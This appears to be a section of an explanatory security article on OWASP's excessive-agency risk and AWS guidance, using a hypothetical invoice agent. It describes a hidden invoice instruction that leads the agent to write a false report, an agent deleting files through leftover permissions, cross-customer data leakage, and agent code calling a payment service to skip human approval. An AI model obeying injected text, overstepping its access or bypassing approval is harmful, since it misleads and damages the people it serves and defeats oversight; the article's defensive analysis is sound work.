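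### The 2026 list and its evidence

In August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 that moved excessive agency from sixth place to third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* attributes the rise to applications that give models more tools to act with. The new edition kept all ten categories from the 2025 edition but changed the positions of eight and renamed one.

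It was also the first edition to use records of real incidents. According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, OWASP drew on 7,714 of them for 25% of the ranking and on a community vote for the other 75%. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert judgment and the incident record agree more clearly on excessive agency than on any other risk.

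Excessive agency's move to third place is weak evidence that losses now come mainly from autonomy, although CyberSaint calls it the clearest signal of this. The ranking is based mostly on opinion, and the category combines three causes, so its position doesn't show whether the systems involved had too much autonomy or too many permissions. A company would need to know which before deciding whether to spend a week on its roles or on an approval process.

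An investigator can often find out whether tighter permissions would have prevented an incident by comparing the permission the agent used with its task. If the task didn't need that permission, a tighter role would have prevented the damage. Otherwise, the company has to look at approvals, checks or the model itself.

After an agent deletes a database, its user may blame the model for ignoring an instruction, while the model's supplier blames the user for giving the agent access. Both can be right, because in OWASP's terms the model's mistake was the trigger and the unnecessary access was a root cause. The user can remove the access but can't guarantee that the model will make no more mistakes.

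OWASP first published a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on 9 December 2025. Its risks include goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse and rogue agents. Tool misuse and privilege abuse overlap with excessive agency, so a company that uses both lists will find some of the same problems under different names. CyberSaint says the two lists are meant to be used together.

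### AWS's two Lenses

AWS addresses the same risk in two collections of advice. The older one, the Generative AI Lens, covers generative AI applications in general. Its *Security* page recommends least privilege for every component, including models, data stores and agent workflows. It also recommends setting clear boundaries on agents' behavior to reduce the risk of unauthorized actions.

AWS later added an introduction to agents to this Lens, according to its announcement. AWS's *Agentic AI* treats agency as a matter of degree and advises customers to increase it only when a task is complex enough to require it. At the low end, an ordinary program follows a mostly fixed path and calls a model for certain decisions. At the high end, a model makes a plan, agents carry out the steps, and another model call decides whether to add more steps.

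The invoice company could apply this advice before it writes any policy. The model could read each invoice and return the amounts as a list, and a fixed program could add them up. The model would then write no code, so a hidden instruction could change only the list. This design would be harder to use for invoices with unusual discounts or several currencies, because the developers would have to write the arithmetic for each kind. If most suppliers send simple invoices, the company could use the fixed program for those and keep the agent for the rest.

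AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* uses a similar four-level scale, based on a system's agency and the human oversight it receives. The lowest level covers systems that people start and that can't make changes on their own. The invoice agent is above that level because it starts on a nightly schedule and writes files.

The newer Agentic AI Lens is more specific about permissions. Besides separate limits for each layer of identity, AWS recommends conditions on the region, the resource's tags, the time and the source network. AWS notes that these conditions limit the circumstances in which a policy's permissions apply, not the permissions themselves. They are more useful against copied credentials than against excessive agency, because a misled agent usually works in its normal place at its normal time. Tags are the exception, because a policy that allows access only to resources an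 administrator has tagged for agents keeps the agent away from everything else.

AWS rates the risk of not following its least-privilege advice as High, but its *Appendix A* lists the same rating for 19 of the Lens's 30 security practices, so the rating doesn't help a company decide what to do first. The appendix also lists minimum permissions as a reliability practice, again rated High. Tight roles can be worth having even for an agent that no outsider can influence, because they limit what the agent can break by mistake.

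### Matching controls to causes

OWASP lists eight measures that can prevent excessive agency. Some of them work differently when the agent runs code that can use its role's credentials:

| Measure | Cause it addresses | Does it limit code that calls AWS directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Offer fewer tools | Functionality | No, if one of the remaining tools runs code |
| Remove unneeded functions from each tool | Functionality | No, for the same reason |
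| Avoid open-ended tools | Functionality | Yes, because the model can no longer run its own code |
| Reduce permissions in other systems | Permissions | Yes |
| Act with the user's own access | Permissions | Yes, if the code can use only credentials limited to that user |
| Require approval for high-impact actions | Autonomy | Only if the agent's role can't take the action without it |
| Check every request in the system that receives it | Permissions and autonomy | Yes |
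| Clean the model's inputs and outputs | None directly, but it can stop some triggers | No |

The measures that still work are the ones that AWS or another outside system enforces, apart from removing the code tool altogether.

OWASP also suggests ways to reduce the damage when prevention fails. In the email example, limiting how many messages the assistant can send would slow the theft. An IAM policy can't set such a limit, because AWS evaluates each request separately and doesn't count them. A role allowed to read invoices under "incoming" can therefore read ten thousand of them as freely as one. To limit this, the company would have to count requests in a broker or gateway and make sure the code had no other route to the files.

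### An unneeded delete permission

Suppose the invoice agent's developers gave it a tool to delete trial reports during testing, and changed its role's policy to permit deleting files under "reports". They forgot to remove either the tool or the permission. Months later, the model mistakes two reports on the same supplier for duplicates and deletes one.

OWASP lists a tool left over from development as an example of excessive functionality. Removing the permission to delete the report would prevent the deletion here, because S3 would deny the request whether it came from the tool or from code the model wrote. If the developers removed only the tool, the model could still write code that deletes the report directly. They should remove the tool as well, or the model may keep calling it even though the calls always fail.

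The security team's boundary doesn't allow deletion, so the permission would never have worked with that boundary on the role. The developers would have noticed during testing and had to find another way to clear the trial reports, such as deleting them themselves.

The default role Unit 42 examined in the starter toolkit had the same problem on a larger scale. Permissions can prevent this kind of harm completely without removing any access the agent needs. But the agent could still overwrite the report, so the company also needs versioning.

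### A needed permission and a false report

A supplier sends an invoice for 12,000 euros, although the items on it add up to 9,000. The invoice also contains a hidden instruction for the agent to report that the total is correct. The model's code writes this false report under "reports", the correct folder for reports.

The agent needs every permission involved, so the least-privilege policy and the permissions boundary both allow the request, whether or not the report is true. Giving the agent credentials for one supplier at a time, or running its code in a sandbox without a role, would not make the report correct.

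The company needs to check the result. In its guidance on data security for agents, AWS recommends validation and approval before an agent reads or changes critical data. If the system that holds the data lacks adequate controls, AWS suggests putting a deterministic broker in front of it, a program that always gives the same answer to the same input. The invoice company could have the broker compare each invoice with the purchase order in its accounting records and hold the payment if the amounts differ. Hidden text can't change how the program compares the two amounts. The agent must not be able to change the purchase orders, and a person would have to review invoices without one.

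Versioning can't repair this report because its first version is already false. The harm occurs later, when the company pays, so delaying payment would leave time to catch the error. The role's permissions help indirectly, because the agent can't change the original invoice that an employee would compare with the report.

### A shared identity and another customer's files

The company then starts selling its invoice-checking service to other businesses. Each customer's invoices have their own prefix in the bucket, and customers' employees can ask the agent questions through a web page. The agent has one role, which can read every customer's prefix.

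An employee of one customer asks for all of this year's invoices from a certain supplier. The model writes code that searches the whole bucket, and the answer includes prices that a competitor paid. Nobody attacked the agent. An administrator who reviewed the role would find nothing to remove, because the agent needs each prefix in the bucket for some customer, even though it doesn't need them all for this request.

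OWASP classes this as excessive permissions and gives the similar example of a tool that should read the current user's documents but connects with an account that can read everyone's. It recommends carrying out each action with the access of the user who requested it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take. Security teams therefore also have to verify on whose behalf the agent acts.

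The customers' employees have no roles in the company's AWS account, so IAM alone can't tell them apart. The web page has to sign each person in and look up which customer they work for. An issuer outside the sandbox can then use the sign-in record to provide credentials that cover only that customer's prefix. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends giving the agent its own identity even when it passes along the user's.

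Approval would be a poor control in this case. The obvious approver is the user, but she would be approving a disclosure to herself and may not realize that some of the files belong to someone else. Removing tools wouldn't work either, because the agent has to read invoices to answer any question.

User-level authorization wouldn't have stopped the email theft. It would limit the assistant to the mailbox owner's access, and the owner is allowed to read and send the messages that the assistant forwarded to the attacker.

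### Human approval

Human approval addresses excessive autonomy, but it depends on permissions. OWASP says developers can build the approval step into the agent's tool or into the system that carries out the action. The choice matters a lot for an agent that runs code. If the payment agent's program asks an employee to confirm each transfer but the agent's role can approve transfers alone, the model's code can call the payment service without asking anyone.

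To make approval binding, the company has to take the permission away from the agent. The payment agent could write a proposed transfer to a queue. An employee would approve it in a separate application, and only that application's role could release the money. The agent must also be unable to sign in to the application or change a proposal after the employee has seen it.

People can't approve every action an agent takes. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) points out that agents chain actions across systems without any one person approving each step, which is much of their appeal. The invoice agent would save little work if an employee had to confirm every file it opened. A reviewer who sees hundreds of harmless requests a night is also likely to approve a harmful one out of habit.

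The Generative AI Lens makes a similar point about reviewing model responses. AWS's *GENSEC02-BP01 Implement guardrails to mitigate harmful or incorrect model responses* says that human review takes the most time and gives the greatest confidence. AWS therefore advises customers to reserve it for the most critical responses and to train reviewers well.

In the Agentic AI Lens, AWS recommends tiers of oversight, with the amount of review depending on the action. AWS rates both this practice and human involvement in critical decisions as High. It rates three practices that help reviewers as Medium: managing how much they have to take in, warning them about possible manipulation, and having several people review critical operations. A company that adopted only the practices rated High could require human approval but leave its reviewers too tired to review well.

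How easily the company can undo an action is a useful guide to the tiers:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice for the current task | No, if the contents leak | Narrow credentials, without approval |
| Write a report | Yes, until someone acts on it | An automatic comparison with the purchase order, and a person for mismatches |
| Delete an old invoice | Yes, while S3 keeps earlier versions | Approval of the list before deletion |
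| Change a supplier's bank details | Only before the next payment | One employee, who confirms the change with the supplier |
| Release a large transfer | Often not | Two employees |

A leak is permanent, but asking for approval each time the agent opens a file would be impractical, so the company has to rely on permissions to limit what the agent can read. Permissions are also the better control for reading, because a person looking at a file name can't tell what the code will do with the contents.

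Reviewers also need information that the agent can't change. A misled model can write a convincing summary of a fraudulent transfer. The approval screen should therefore show the original invoice and the bank details from the company's own records. If it includes the agent's explanation, it should do so only as a supplement.

### Whether better-behaved models need tight roles

Some companies may expect, with some reason, to need fewer of these controls as models become more reliable. OWASP lists a poorly performing model as one of the triggers of excessive agency, and a better model should misread fewer invoices and write less code that deletes the wrong file. The improvement matters most in cases such as the false report, where the agent needs the permission it misuses and the role therefore can't prevent the misuse.

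For unneeded permissions, the argument is much weaker. A rough estimate of the harm shows why:

```
expected loss per night = n × p × L
```

Here n is the number of tasks, p is the chance that a task causes harm, and L is the average damage when one does. A better model lowers p and a tighter role lowers L. Because the three are multiplied, halving L halves the loss however small p is.

Better models also encourage companies to use agents more. Suppose a new model reduces p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the company responds by raising the number of invoices from 100 a night to 2,000. The expected number of harmful tasks rises from 0.1 to 0.2 a night. If the company also gives the agent more permissions because it now trusts the model, L rises too.

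The estimate is probably too optimistic about attacks. The company would measure p on ordinary invoices, but an attacker can try many hidden instructions and keep using the one that works. An average also hides the worst case. Losing one report a year and losing the whole archive once in a century might have the same expected cost, but the company might not survive losing the archive.

Some harm doesn't depend on the model's behavior. For example, a tampered software library could misuse the role's credentials, and so could someone who has copied them. A model that makes fewer mistakes may also be better at getting around a restriction when something misleads it.

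In OWASP's announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list and works for the security company Exabeam, argues that security must be designed on the assumption that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, with enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do. Exabeam and many of the project's sponsors sell security products, so they have an interest in that view. But a company can delete an unused permission from a policy without buying a product or limiting the agent's work.

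Human review is different because it takes time on every task. If the invoice agent's reports match the purchase orders for several months, the company could reasonably have an employee check one matching report in ten instead of all. The company should return to checking every report when it changes the model or gives the agent a new kind of task, because the earlier results came from a different system.
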